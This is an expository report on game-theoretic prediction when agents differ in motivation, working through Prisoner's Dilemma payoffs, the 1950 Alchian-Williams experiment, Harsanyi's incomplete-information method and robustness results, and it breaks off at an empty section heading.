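# Predicting outcomes when interacting agents have different motivations

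## The Prisoner's Dilemma, motivations and what counts as a prediction

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each agent's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The agents can be people, firms, states, animals or computer programs. Economists and biologists use the theory to forecast how such situations end, which requires an assumption about what the agents want. They usually assume that all the agents have the same motivation, most often to get as much money or as many points as possible. In most real groups, some members care how the others fare, or whether the split is fair, and they interact with members who care about neither. Researchers disagree about how well the outcome in such a group can be predicted, partly because they disagree about what should count as a prediction.

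A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and rules that determine what each player gets for every combination of actions. The material payoff is what a player gets under these rules, such as money or points. A player's motivation is how it ranks the outcomes, and this ranking may reflect concern for others, fairness or relative standing. Agents in one system have heterogeneous motivations when they rank the outcomes by different standards. A fixed model cannot represent such differences because it assigns every agent the same motivation and the same decision rule in advance.

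### Two selfish players

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story for an audience of Stanford psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), an entry last revised in 2025. A prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and offers each a deal. Whatever the other does, each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Without the prison, each player either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (confesses), and the material payoffs might look like this, with the row player's payoff first:

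| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four payoffs has a conventional letter. A player who defects alone gets T (temptation, here 5), two cooperators get R each (reward, 3), two defectors get P each (punishment, 1), and a player who cooperates alone gets S (sucker's payoff, 0). A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

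A player who cares only about its own payoff does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the other cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. If both players care only about their own payoffs, both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. A situation in which each agent gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

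As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. A player does not have to guess what the other wants or plans. Most of the difficulties later in this report arise when players do have to make that guess.

For games without a dominant action, theorists use a weaker idea, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own. A strategy is a plan for what an agent does after every history it can observe. In a game played once, it is an action or a random choice between actions with fixed probabilities (a mixed strategy). If both players are selfish, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the game in the table above.

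### An altruist at the same table

Players' motivations can change while the payoff table stays the same. For example, a player might value an outcome at its own payoff plus w times the other player's payoff. A selfish player has w = 0, and a player with w = 1 cares about the other as much as about itself. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) traces this approach to the 1880s.

Against a defector, this player gets 0 + 5w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting, so it cooperates if w exceeds 1/4. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 + 0w by defecting, so it cooperates only if w exceeds 2/3. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) gives the cutoffs for any such table as (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector and (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator.

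A mild altruist, with w between 1/4 and 2/3, cooperates with a defector but defects against a cooperator, because cooperating with a defector helps the other player more and requires a smaller sacrifice. It lowers the altruist's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, from 1 to 5. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the altruist's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by only 3.

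Two such players no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma. With w = 1/2, each values defecting alone at 5, mutual cooperation at 4.5, cooperating alone at 2.5 and mutual defection at 1.5. The order is now T > R > S > P, and a game with that order is called Chicken, after a contest in which two motorists drive at each other and can swerve or go straight. Merrick and Shafi (2013) use it as one of their four basic games in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*. Chicken has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and a third in which both choose at random, each cooperating with probability 2/3 when w = 1/2. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium the agents end up in, or which player gives way. The process that does is called equilibrium selection.

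The altruist's choice is easy to predict outside the middle range. Cooperation dominates when the weight on the other player's welfare is above 2/3, and defection dominates when it is below 1/4. A player with a weight of 0.2 therefore behaves in this game exactly like one with a weight of zero. These cutoffs depend on how altruism is modeled. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines the threshold as a ratio of logarithms of payoffs, which would give a different value for the same game.

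### Envy and guilt

A concern for fairness is a different motivation from altruism, and the best-known formula for it comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). A player who receives x while the other receives y values the outcome at

x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

The first penalty applies when the player has less than the other, and α measures how much the player dislikes being behind (envy). The second applies when the player has more, and β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead (guilt). Both penalties are zero when the payoffs are equal.

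Against a cooperator, this player gets 3 by cooperating, with nothing subtracted because the payoffs are equal. If it defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, which it values at 5 − 5β. It therefore cooperates if β exceeds 0.4. Hashidate's general form of this threshold is (T − R)/(T − S). Against a defector, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 − 5α by cooperating, so it defects however little envy it feels. The guilty player thus wants to match the other's move, whereas the mild altruist does the opposite. It is a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates if it expects enough others to do so.

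Two players with guilt above 0.4 face a Stag Hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, since neither wants to exploit the other, and so is mutual defection, since neither wants to be exploited. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but they may still end up defecting because cooperating is worth the risk only when trust is high. With α and β both at 1/2, a player does better by cooperating only if it thinks the other is more than 7/8 likely to cooperate. Without envy but with the same guilt, that threshold drops to 2/3.

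*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) sorts two-player games of this kind by the signs of T − R, what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and P − S, what it gains by defecting on a defector. Experimenters often call these differences greed and fear. If both are positive, defection dominates. If only greed is positive, the game is Chicken, and if only fear is positive, it is a Stag Hunt. For a selfish player in the table above, greed is 2 and fear is 1. Altruism changes them to 2 − 3w and 1 − 4w, so both shrink as w grows, and fear changes sign first. Fairness changes them to 2 − 5β and 1 + 5α, so guilt (β) can remove greed, while envy (α) adds to fear.

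### Who meets whom

Pairing players with these three motivations produces six different situations from the same payoff table. The altruist below has w = 1/2, the fairness-minded player has α = β = 1/2, and each player knows the other's motivation. Payoffs are material and listed in the same order as the players in each pair.

| Pair | What happens in equilibrium | Material payoffs |
|---|---|---|
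| Selfish, selfish | Both defect | 1, 1 |
| Selfish, altruist | The selfish player defects, the altruist cooperates | 5, 0 |
| Selfish, fairness-minded | Both defect | 1, 1 |
| Altruist, altruist | One cooperates and one defects, either way round; or each cooperates with probability 2/3 | 5, 0 or 0, 5; or about 2.6 each on average |
| Altruist, fairness-minded | The altruist cooperates with probability 7/8, the fairness-minded player with probability 2/3 | About 2.2 and 3.3 on average |
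| Fairness-minded, fairness-minded | Both cooperate, or both defect; or each cooperates with probability 7/8 | 3, 3 or 1, 1; or about 2.9 each on average |

A fixed model with selfish players predicts mutual defection in every row. That prediction is correct in two rows and may be correct in the last.

An altruist does worst against a selfish player, getting nothing and still having no wish to change its action. *The pursuit of happiness* (2025), which studies a different formula for concern about others, also finds that one player can exploit a prosocial one in equilibrium. One altruist can also exploit another. A player with w = 1/2 will defect against one with w = 0.8, because the second player cooperates whatever the first does.

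In the row with an altruist and a fairness-minded player, no pair of definite actions is stable. The altruist wants to do the opposite of its partner and the partner wants to do the same as the altruist, so one of them would always rather switch. The only stable outcome is for them to choose at random. This instability does not arise in a model with two altruists or two fairness-minded players, and averaging the two motivations would not produce it.

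The fairness-minded player's behaviour depends most on who its partner is. It defects against a selfish partner and may cooperate with one like itself, so an observer who watched it play only with selfish players could not tell it apart from them. Fehr and Schmidt concluded more generally that the economic environment determines whether the fair or the selfish types dominate behaviour in equilibrium. In this game, one selfish player is enough to make a fair one defect, but they note that cooperation can be stable in games where players can pay to punish free riders.

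All of this works in theory. Merrick and Shafi describe the general situation well by treating players with different motives as perceiving different games in the same matrix. But an experimenter sees only the matrix and the moves, and has to infer from them which game each player perceives.

### Alchian and Williams, 1950

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher met that problem in the first experiment on the game. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and wanted to know whether real players would arrive at the Nash equilibrium. In January 1950 they had two colleagues play a lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times in a row: Armen Alchian, an economist at UCLA, and John Williams, of RAND. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, in cents, with Alchian's first:

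| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

If both players care only about their own money, the theory predicts defection in all 100 rounds. Both defect in round 100 because no later rounds remain for their choices to influence. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to round 1. Alchian would finish with nothing and Williams with 50 cents, whereas cooperating in every round would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar respectively.

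Alchian cooperated in 68 of the 100 rounds and Williams in 78, according to *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a Stanford University student project page. Roth puts their earnings at 40 and 65 cents. These four figures imply that both players cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, only Alchian defected in 18, and only Williams defected in 8. The selfish forecast, that both would always defect, was wrong for 146 of the 200 moves.

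Both men wrote comments as they played. Williams saw early that they would do better by cooperating and waited for Alchian to see it too, which took about ten rounds. After that, Alchian still defected from time to time, Williams punished each defection on the next move, and their comments grew heated. Williams called his partner a "stinker" and "a shady character", and Alchian complained that Williams "won't share".

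The LessWrong forum post *fairness vs goodness* quotes from these logs and interprets them as a clash of aims. It suggests that Alchian thought roughly equal totals were the natural outcome to settle on, while Williams was trying to enforce the outcome with the largest joint total. The numbers fit this fairly well. Each round of mutual cooperation put Williams half a cent further ahead, and each lone defection by Alchian closed the gap by two cents, so one defection for every four cooperative rounds would have kept them level. Alchian defected alone 18 times against 60 rounds of mutual cooperation, which is slightly more often than that, though some of the 18 probably date from the opening rounds. This doesn't prove the interpretation, because a purely selfish Alchian who was bargaining for a bigger share might have played the same way and written the same complaints.

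John Nash, whose equilibrium the experiment was meant to test, had a more basic objection, which Flood printed in his report. Nash wrote that the players had played one large game of many moves rather than 100 separate games, so a strategy included reactions to what the other player had done. Constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium of the large game. But if both players cooperated until the other defected and then defected ever after, neither could gain much by deviating. By defecting in the last round, Alchian could add at most half a cent to his 50 cents, and Williams at most one cent to his dollar. In a game with no known end, this strategy would be a true equilibrium. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, it is an equilibrium for two selfish players if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. Nash thought nobody could reason back through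 100 rounds, so he expected something close to cooperation, with some defection at the end and a few earlier defections to test the other player.

That is close to what happened. Both men cooperated from round 83 to round 98, Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100. Nash was surprised, though, by how much money they had wasted before that. He suggested a different design, with players who changed partners every round and learned nothing about the others' choices until the end. Flood and Dresher welcomed the comments but said they would not change their interpretation. They took the result as evidence against the Nash equilibrium and for a principle of splitting the difference. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) later proposed adding this principle to the usual theory.

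Nash had the stronger argument about method. Repetition gives selfish players a reason to cooperate, so cooperation in a repeated game does not reveal what the players want. Fehr and Fischbacher make the same distinction in *Why social preferences matter*. People with a preference for reciprocity respond to kind or hostile treatment even when they cannot gain materially from it, whereas a selfish player in a repeated game returns favours because it expects to profit later. Alchian and Williams could have cooperated for either reason.

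They were also only one pair. The mathematician Howard Raiffa ran informal trials at about the same time, and neither his "tutored" nor his "untutored" subjects followed the backward argument. Ten years later, however, Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tried to explain why other recent experiments had found little cooperation even with repetition. Lave attributed most of the conflict between results to differences in experimental technique between economists and psychologists, so one laboratory's cooperation rate did not yet establish how people in general behave.

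### Four kinds of prediction

Flood and Dresher tested the boldest kind of forecast, one that names a single action, such as "Two selfish players who meet once will both defect." Such a forecast is easy to test because one cooperative move contradicts it. It can be made only when the motivations leave a player one thing to do, as in the first three rows of the table of pairings.

A predicted frequency covers many rounds or many players, so no single round can refute it. For example, if altruists with w = 1/2 settle into the random equilibrium of Chicken, they cooperate two-thirds of the time. The frequency can also be right while the account of the agents is wrong, since the same two-thirds would appear in a population where two agents in three always cooperate and the third never does. That error hardly matters to an insurer who needs only the total, but it matters a good deal to someone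 about to deal with one of the agents.

Some models predict only a set of possible outcomes. For two fairness-minded players who each choose a definite action, the set is mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This prediction is informative because it rules out one-sided exploitation. If the players can randomize, any of the four outcomes can occur in a single round, so the prediction rules none of them out. A narrower prediction requires a theory of equilibrium selection as well as an account of the players' motivations.

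The last kind of prediction gives the direction of a change. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 3.2, the two altruists' cooperation rate in the random equilibrium rises from 2/3 to 5/6. Hashidate shows that in this range a higher reward always increases cooperation, and a higher payoff for mutual defection reduces it. If the temptation falls from 5 to 4, the guilt needed to cooperate with a cooperator falls from 0.4 to 0.25, so more people should feel enough guilt to do so. A forecaster can be quite wrong about the level of cooperation and still be right about the direction it will move, which is often what a person choosing the rules wants to know.

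Directional forecasts have the better record. Hashidate cites two meta-analyses, by Mengel (2018) and by Gächter and colleagues (2024), which confirm that cooperation rates vary systematically with the payoffs of the game. The selfish fixed model fails this test as well, because it forecasts no cooperation in a one-shot game whenever T > R > P > S, however large or small the payoffs are. Mosteller and Nogee (1951) came to a similar view of their own method in an early study of individual choice. They estimated each subject's attitude to money from simple gambles and used it to forecast the same person's choices in harder ones. They wrote of the forecasts that "their general direction is correct", though they had hoped for better. Roth thinks many experimental economists would still say the same.

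### A fixed model failing and every model failing

The forecast of 100 defections rested on the assumptions that each man cared only about his own cents, reasoned back from the last round, and was sure the other would do the same. Alchian and Williams's play shows that at least one of these assumptions was false, but not which one. Experimenters have long known that it may be the assumption about motivation. Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering, who ran another early set of games, noticed that players in symmetric positions often agreed on equal shares, and advised later experimenters to use asymmetric games. Roth takes this advice as an admission that a sense of fairness can overwhelm the cash incentives, so that the subjects play a different game from the one the experimenter designed.

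A fixed model can therefore fail, and with mixed motivations it often will. The table of pairings is nearly enough to establish this. The claim that *every* model fails is much stronger. It means that no model can forecast an action, a frequency, a useful set or a direction better than guesswork, even if the model measures the agents' motivations first and allows them to differ. Failures of the selfish model, however many, can't establish this stronger claim. Defending it requires an argument that some limits on prediction would remain even if the motivations were known exactly.

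People who like models with rich motivations are prone to the opposite mistake, which is choosing the motivation after seeing the result. The modeller can then explain mutual defection by saying that both players had w = 0, mutual cooperation by saying that they had w = 0.8, and a round where only one cooperated by saying that they had w = 0.5. Because this approach could have fit any outcome of the round, it did not predict the one that occurred.

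The remedy is to specify the motivations beforehand, using other evidence, and then forecast behaviour in games, or by people, not used to build the model. This test, called out-of-sample prediction, distinguishes a model of diverse motivations from an explanation devised afterwards. Economists who measure how common each motivation is in a population have tried to pass it.

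## The view that outcomes follow once motivations are part of the game

On one view, these failures came from wrong assumptions about motivations, and the theory itself was sound. A game-theoretic model starts from how each player ranks the outcomes, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't require players to rank them alike or to care about money. The table of pairings above used the same reasoning that predicts mutual defection between selfish players, but with different payoffs, and four of its six rows had a single equilibrium. If a forecast fails because the forecaster misjudged what people want, the forecaster should correct the motivations and solve the game again.

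That table assumed that each player knows the other's motivation, but strangers seldom do. To be of much use, the view also has to cover players who are unsure what kind of opponent they face. The economist John Harsanyi showed how to do this in a three-part paper published in 1967 and 1968, and economists still use his method.

### Harsanyi's method

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, began with a problem that had held the theory back. Suppose two players don't know each other's motivation. The first player's choice depends on what it thinks the second wants, and also on what it thinks the second thinks the first wants, because the second will act on that belief. This regress never ends, so a direct model would need a probability distribution over motivations, a distribution over those distributions, and so on.

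Harsanyi avoided this regress by replacing the original game with an equivalent one that opens with a lottery. The construction has five steps.

1. The modeller lists the types each player could be. A type is a player's private characteristics, chiefly its motivation and its beliefs, so two players with the same motivation are different types if one expects kindness and the other doesn't.
2. The modeller assigns a probability to every combination of types. All the players know these probabilities, which game theorists call the common prior.
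3. Chance draws one combination, and each player learns only its own type.
4. Each player uses its own type and the common prior to work out how likely the others' types are.
5. Each player's strategy names an action for every type it might have been. A set of strategies is a Bayesian equilibrium if every type's action is the best it can do, given its beliefs and the others' strategies.

The fifth step is to work out what a selfish player would have done as an altruist. This matters because the opponent doesn't know whether the player is selfish or altruistic and has to allow for both.

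Players still have beliefs about each other's beliefs, but the modeller can compute these from the common prior instead of writing them down one layer at a time. In Harsanyi's example of price competition between two firms, two chance events set the firms' costs and finances, and two more set how much each firm learns about the other. The method also covers ignorance that seems unrelated to motivation. If a player doesn't know whether its opponent can make a certain move, the modeller can treat the move as available and assume that some types of opponent dislike it so much that they never make it.

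In Harsanyi's second interpretation of the lottery, chance draws the players from populations that contain a mixture of types. The method can then be used to forecast outcomes from the share of each type in a population.

### When 85% is enough and 75% is not

Suppose a population contains selfish players and fair-minded ones whose envy and guilt, in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, are both 0.6. Chance pairs them to play the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 once. A fair-minded player values mutual cooperation at 3, cooperating alone at −3, defecting alone at 2 and mutual defection at 1. If it expects a share p of the others to cooperate, its two actions are worth

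cooperate: 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

defect: 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting for the fair-minded player when 6p − 3 ≥ p + 1, which means p ≥ 0.8. The fair-minded player therefore cooperates only if it expects at least 80% of the others to cooperate. Selfish players defect whatever they expect others to do.

If 85% of the population are fair-minded and they all cooperate, each has an 85% chance of meeting a cooperator. Cooperating is then worth 2.1 and defecting 1.85, so none of them wants to switch, and cooperation among the fair-minded is an equilibrium. If only 75% are fair-minded, the chance of meeting a cooperator can't exceed 75% even if they all cooperate. Cooperating is then worth at most 1.5, and defecting would be worth 1.75. Every fair-minded player can work this out, so they all defect, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

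A fixed model can't account for both populations. If it assumes selfish players, it predicts no cooperation in either, which is right when 75% of players are fair-minded but misses the cooperation that is possible at 85%. Giving every player the population's average motivation doesn't help. At 75%, average guilt is 0.45, which is above the 0.4 needed to cooperate with a cooperator. Identical players with that average could cooperate fully, but nobody cooperates in the actual mixed population.

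The forecast is a single outcome at 75% but a set of possible outcomes at 85%. If the fair-minded players expect each other to defect, they all defect, which is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, exactly 80% of the population cooperates and the fair-minded players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

The share of each type doesn't determine the outcome either, because the common prior gives the probability of each combination of types. Suppose 75% of the players are fair-minded but players tend to meet their own type, so that in 64 of every 100 pairs both are fair-minded, in 22 only one is, and in 14 neither is. A fair-minded player now has a 64 in 75 chance, or about 85%, of meeting another, and cooperation becomes possible again.

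### Cooperation between selfish players

Harsanyi's method can also explain why two players who really are selfish might cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, backward reasoning rules out cooperation if each player is certain that the other is selfish and reasons the same way. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) weakened that certainty slightly by assuming that one player sees a small probability that its opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

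A simplified calculation shows why a small probability is enough. Suppose a selfish player will play N rounds against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat with probability d and otherwise always defects. The player could defect in every round. Or it could cooperate until the last round and defect then, switching to permanent defection if the opponent defects first. The totals with the usual payoffs are:

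| | Opponent plays tit-for-tat | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in every round | N + 4 | N |
| Cooperate until the last round | 3N + 2 | N − 1 |

Over N rounds, cooperating gains 2N − 2 against tit-for-tat and loses 1 against a constant defector. If d is the probability that the other player uses tit-for-tat, cooperating is the better plan when d(2N − 2) > 1 − d, or d > 1/(2N − 1). That threshold is 1/19, or about 5.3%, for ten rounds and about 0.5% for 100. With Alchian and Williams's unequal payoffs, the thresholds over 100 rounds are about 2% for Alchian and 3% for Williams. Either man could therefore find cooperation worth trying without being generous or thinking the other was.

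The simplified opponent is unrealistic, because a selfish player wouldn't defect in every round against someone willing to cooperate. In the full equilibrium, both players think ahead. An opponent who isn't committed to tit-for-tat knows that its first unprovoked defection will reveal this, after which both players will reason backward from the last round and defect until the end. It therefore imitates tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain to make this worthwhile. Since both kinds of opponent behave alike during these rounds, the other player learns nothing about which kind it faces and keeps cooperating too.

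Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a limit that depends on the payoffs and on d, but not on the length of the game, so players must cooperate in most rounds of a long game. They also looked separately at equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and d at 5%, their formula rules out defection in these equilibria while more than 123 rounds remain, so the first 877 rounds of a 1,000-round game are fully cooperative. The formula doesn't rule out defection in any round of a ten-round game. They say their limits are loose, and describe a case where the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds although they would expect it only in the final round.

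This can work even when nobody is fooled. The paper also describes a case in which the opponent is selfish and the first player knows it, but the opponent isn't sure that the first player knows. The opponent keeps pretending not to be selfish, hoping to be believed, and the first player pretends to believe it because doing so is to the first player's advantage. The result is the same with another layer of doubt about who knows what.

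The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma probably provides the best single argument for this view. The fixed model predicts that two selfish players will defect in all 100 rounds. Once the model includes a realistic doubt about the other player's motives, it predicts that the same players will cooperate for most of a long game, and it also predicts when they will stop. Andreoni and Miller tested this extended model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it appears to predict well.

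A small chance of tit-for-tat guarantees cooperation in a long game, but a second model in the 1982 paper gives a weaker result. In this model, the unlikely type is a player who prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, much like the fair-minded player above. Long cooperation is again an equilibrium, but only if each player has doubts about the other. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, because each player will cooperate only if they expect the other to.

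### The folk theorem

The folk theorem shows that a repeated game can have a vast number of equilibria even when every player knows exactly what the others want. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states it in terms of the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold someone down. In the usual prisoner's dilemma table this is 1, because a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. If the game goes on indefinitely and the players care enough about the future, any pair of average payoffs that the table makes possible and that gives both players more than 1 can arise in equilibrium.

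In the simplest case, each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, so both keep cooperating and get 3 per round. The same threat can support other agreed patterns of moves, such as one in which the first player always cooperates and the second defects every other round, for averages of 1.5 and 4. The first player accepts this because the alternative is 1 per round forever. The threat is credible because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, so neither player would want to abandon it alone.

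Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a small doubt about types in a finite game, as in the 1982 paper, leaves few equilibria only when the kind of unusual type is given. Earlier models of this sort did have fewer equilibria, but if the modeller may choose the type, a tiny probability of meeting it can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

If each player has a 1% chance of being "crazy", a sane first player has a reason to follow the lopsided pattern and let itself be exploited in every other round. "Crazy" is their word for a type that follows the pattern until somebody departs from it and then always defects. A sane first player that departs gains at most a few points once and then gets 1 per round, while conforming gives it at least a 1% chance of averaging 1.5 for the rest of the game. By the reasoning in their proof, conforming is better whenever more than about 1,000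 rounds remain. In a game of 100,000 rounds, both players would therefore keep to the pattern for about 99% of the rounds, even though almost certainly neither would be crazy.

*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* reaches a similar result without assuming odd types of player. A very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible, and more generally lets players approximate any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone.

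Fudenberg and Maskin pointed out that a modeller can still argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how plausible the required type is. That seems right. Many people return favours and injuries, and tit-for-tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for strategies in the repeated game. It is much harder to think of anyone committed to being exploited in every second round and to punishing any change in the arrangement. But this argument rests on evidence about people, which the modeller has to bring in from outside the theory.

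### Beliefs about beliefs

Harsanyi's lottery usually did not take place. Two strangers meet with their own beliefs, and the modeller invents a common prior that would have produced those beliefs. *If more than Analytical Modeling is Needed* (Tagiew, 2011) gives the example of a poker player with cards up her sleeve, who knows she is not playing the game her opponent thinks they are playing. If the modeller also includes the opponent's suspicions, and her guesses about those suspicions, the game may become too large to solve. Any workable prior therefore simplifies the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs.

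In 2007 the economists Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, showed how much this simplification can matter. Their result concerns rationalizable actions. To find them, a theorist deletes every action that isn't a best reply to any belief about the other players, then repeats this with the remaining actions until there is nothing more to delete. Every equilibrium action survives, and often others do too. The theorem states that if a player has several rationalizable actions, each of them is the only rationalizable action for some other player with almost identical beliefs. The two players' beliefs can be as close as anyone likes through any finite number of layers of belief.

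The e-mail game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein devised in 1989, illustrates the theorem and can also be applied to the fair-minded players above. Suppose player 2 is certainly fair-minded, and player 1 has a 1% chance of being selfish and is otherwise fair-minded. If player 1 is fair-minded, its computer sends a message saying so. Player 2's computer confirms the message, player 1's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 3% chance of being lost. Each player sees how many messages its own computer has sent and received, and then they play once.

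If player 2 has received nothing, it puts the chance that player 1 is selfish at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03), or about 25%. The chance that player 1 will cooperate is then at most 75%, below the 80% player 2 needs, so player 2 defects. A fair-minded player 1 that has received no confirmation knows that either its message or the reply was lost, and that the message is slightly more likely to have been lost. It therefore thinks player 2 will probably defect, and defects as well. If player 2 has received exactly one message, it reasons in the same way about player 1. The same argument applies at each further step, so both players defect however many messages get through. On average the exchange runs to about 33 messages, by which time each knows that the other is fair-minded, knows that the other knows, and so on through many layers. Without the messages, a 99% chance of facing a fair-minded player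 would have been more than enough for cooperation.

The same kind of chain can also lead to cooperation. In this version, an altruist who cooperates whatever happens replaces the selfish type, with a probability of 80% instead of 1%, and 90% of messages are lost. Player 2 then cooperates even if it has received nothing, because the chance that player 1 is the altruist is about 82%. The same step-by-step reasoning then makes cooperation the only rationalizable action, however many messages arrive. After a long enough exchange, a researcher who observed the first 20 layers of the players' beliefs would find them the same as in the first story.

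Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the only predictions robust to small errors about players' beliefs are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy. This is a problem for theories of equilibrium selection, because a rule that picks one of several equilibria gives a forecast that may depend on beliefs about other players' beliefs, which nobody can observe. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2009) extends the result to games without a fixed end. In those games, it undermines even the modest forecast that players cooperate in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if that forecast relies on a selection rule.

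Some forecasts hold even if the players' beliefs change slightly. Two players who are known to be selfish and meet once each have only one rationalizable action. So does everyone in the population with 75% fair-minded players, where that action is defection. The forecast of cooperation with 85% fair-minded players does not hold under such changes, and it already depended on the players expecting each other to cooperate.

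The theorem also requires the strong assumption that every action is dominant for some type the players can imagine. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that this makes the test of robustness needlessly demanding in many settings. For instance, if everyone knows that unconditional cooperators don't exist, the argument in the second e-mail story has no first step.

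Another objection is that the second story doesn't make a small change to a game between two fair-minded players, since it began with an 80% chance of an altruist. Kajii and Morris (1997), whose work Weinstein and Yildiz discuss, require the probabilities in the common prior to stay close to those of the original game. Only the first story meets this standard, which is the better one for forecasting the behaviour of a population with known shares of each type. The standard makes forecasts of defection in this game quite safe, but it doesn't make forecasts of cooperation any safer, because a 1% chance of a selfish player was enough to undo cooperation.

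### Predicting a range

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris respond to this by making less specific predictions. In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (2016), they separate the basic game from the information structure, which is what the players observe before they choose. The basic game consists of the actions, the payoffs and the common prior over whatever affects the payoffs, including the players' motivations. A forecaster may have a fair idea of the basic game but hardly any idea of what the players observe. They therefore hold the basic game fixed and find every outcome that could arise if the players have at least some minimum information. They call each such outcome a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

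*Robust Predictions in Games* (2023) describes the usual way to find these outcomes without going through every possible information structure. One imagines a mediator who knows all the facts and privately recommends an action to each player. An outcome is possible if no player can gain by disobeying.

In the earlier population, where 75% of players are fair-minded and pairs are random, everyone defects if players know only their own type. If each fair-minded player also sees a reliable record of its partner's type, fair-minded players can cooperate with each other and defect against selfish players. The share of players who cooperate then rises from zero to about 56% (0.75 × 0.75).

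A less reliable record can raise the share of cooperators further. Suppose the record approves every fair-minded partner but also, by mistake, three-quarters of the selfish ones. An approved partner is then fair-minded with a probability of 80%, which is just enough for cooperation. Fair-minded players therefore cooperate with every approved partner, and the share of cooperators reaches 70%. Some of them are cooperating with selfish partners they would have defected against if they had recognised them.

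No information structure can produce more cooperation than that. Selfish players never obey a recommendation to cooperate. A fair-minded player obeys only if its partner is at least 80% likely to cooperate too, so for every four times it cooperates with a cooperator, it can cooperate with a defector at most once. If the fair-minded share is s, two fair-minded players meet with probability s². The cooperation rate is therefore at most 1.25s² when s is 80% or less, and at most s when s is higher.

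| Fair-minded share | Cooperation if players know only their own type | Cooperation under any information |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 to 5% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 to 31% |
| 75% | 0 | 0 to 70% |
| 85% | 0, 80% or 85% | 0 to 85% |

This makes the forecast less precise. At a share of 75%, the single number becomes a range that excludes little apart from near-universal cooperation. At 85%, it excludes only cooperation by selfish players, which nobody expected. The range also gives no probabilities, so 2% and 60% are equally consistent with it. Knowing more about how the players get their information can narrow the range. *Robust Predictions in Games*, for example, studies players who have to pay for information and finds that their behaviour must satisfy a second constraint as well as obedience.

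If the basic game is right, the forecaster can make a claim that holds whatever unseen messages the players receive or private suspicions they have. If one person in five is fair-minded, cooperation above 5% in this one-shot game would refute the model. Whether that forecast is useful depends on the 20% figure and on the envy and guilt values of 0.6 used to derive the 80% threshold. These figures have to come from observing people.

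## The view that motivations can be measured and behaviour forecast

Many experimental economists think that people want different things, but in few enough ways that a researcher can sort them into types, count each type and forecast behaviour from the counts. They forecast aggregate behaviour, such as the average contribution to a common fund, and how it changes with the payoffs. They don't claim to know what a particular person will do in a given round.

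### Asking for the whole strategy

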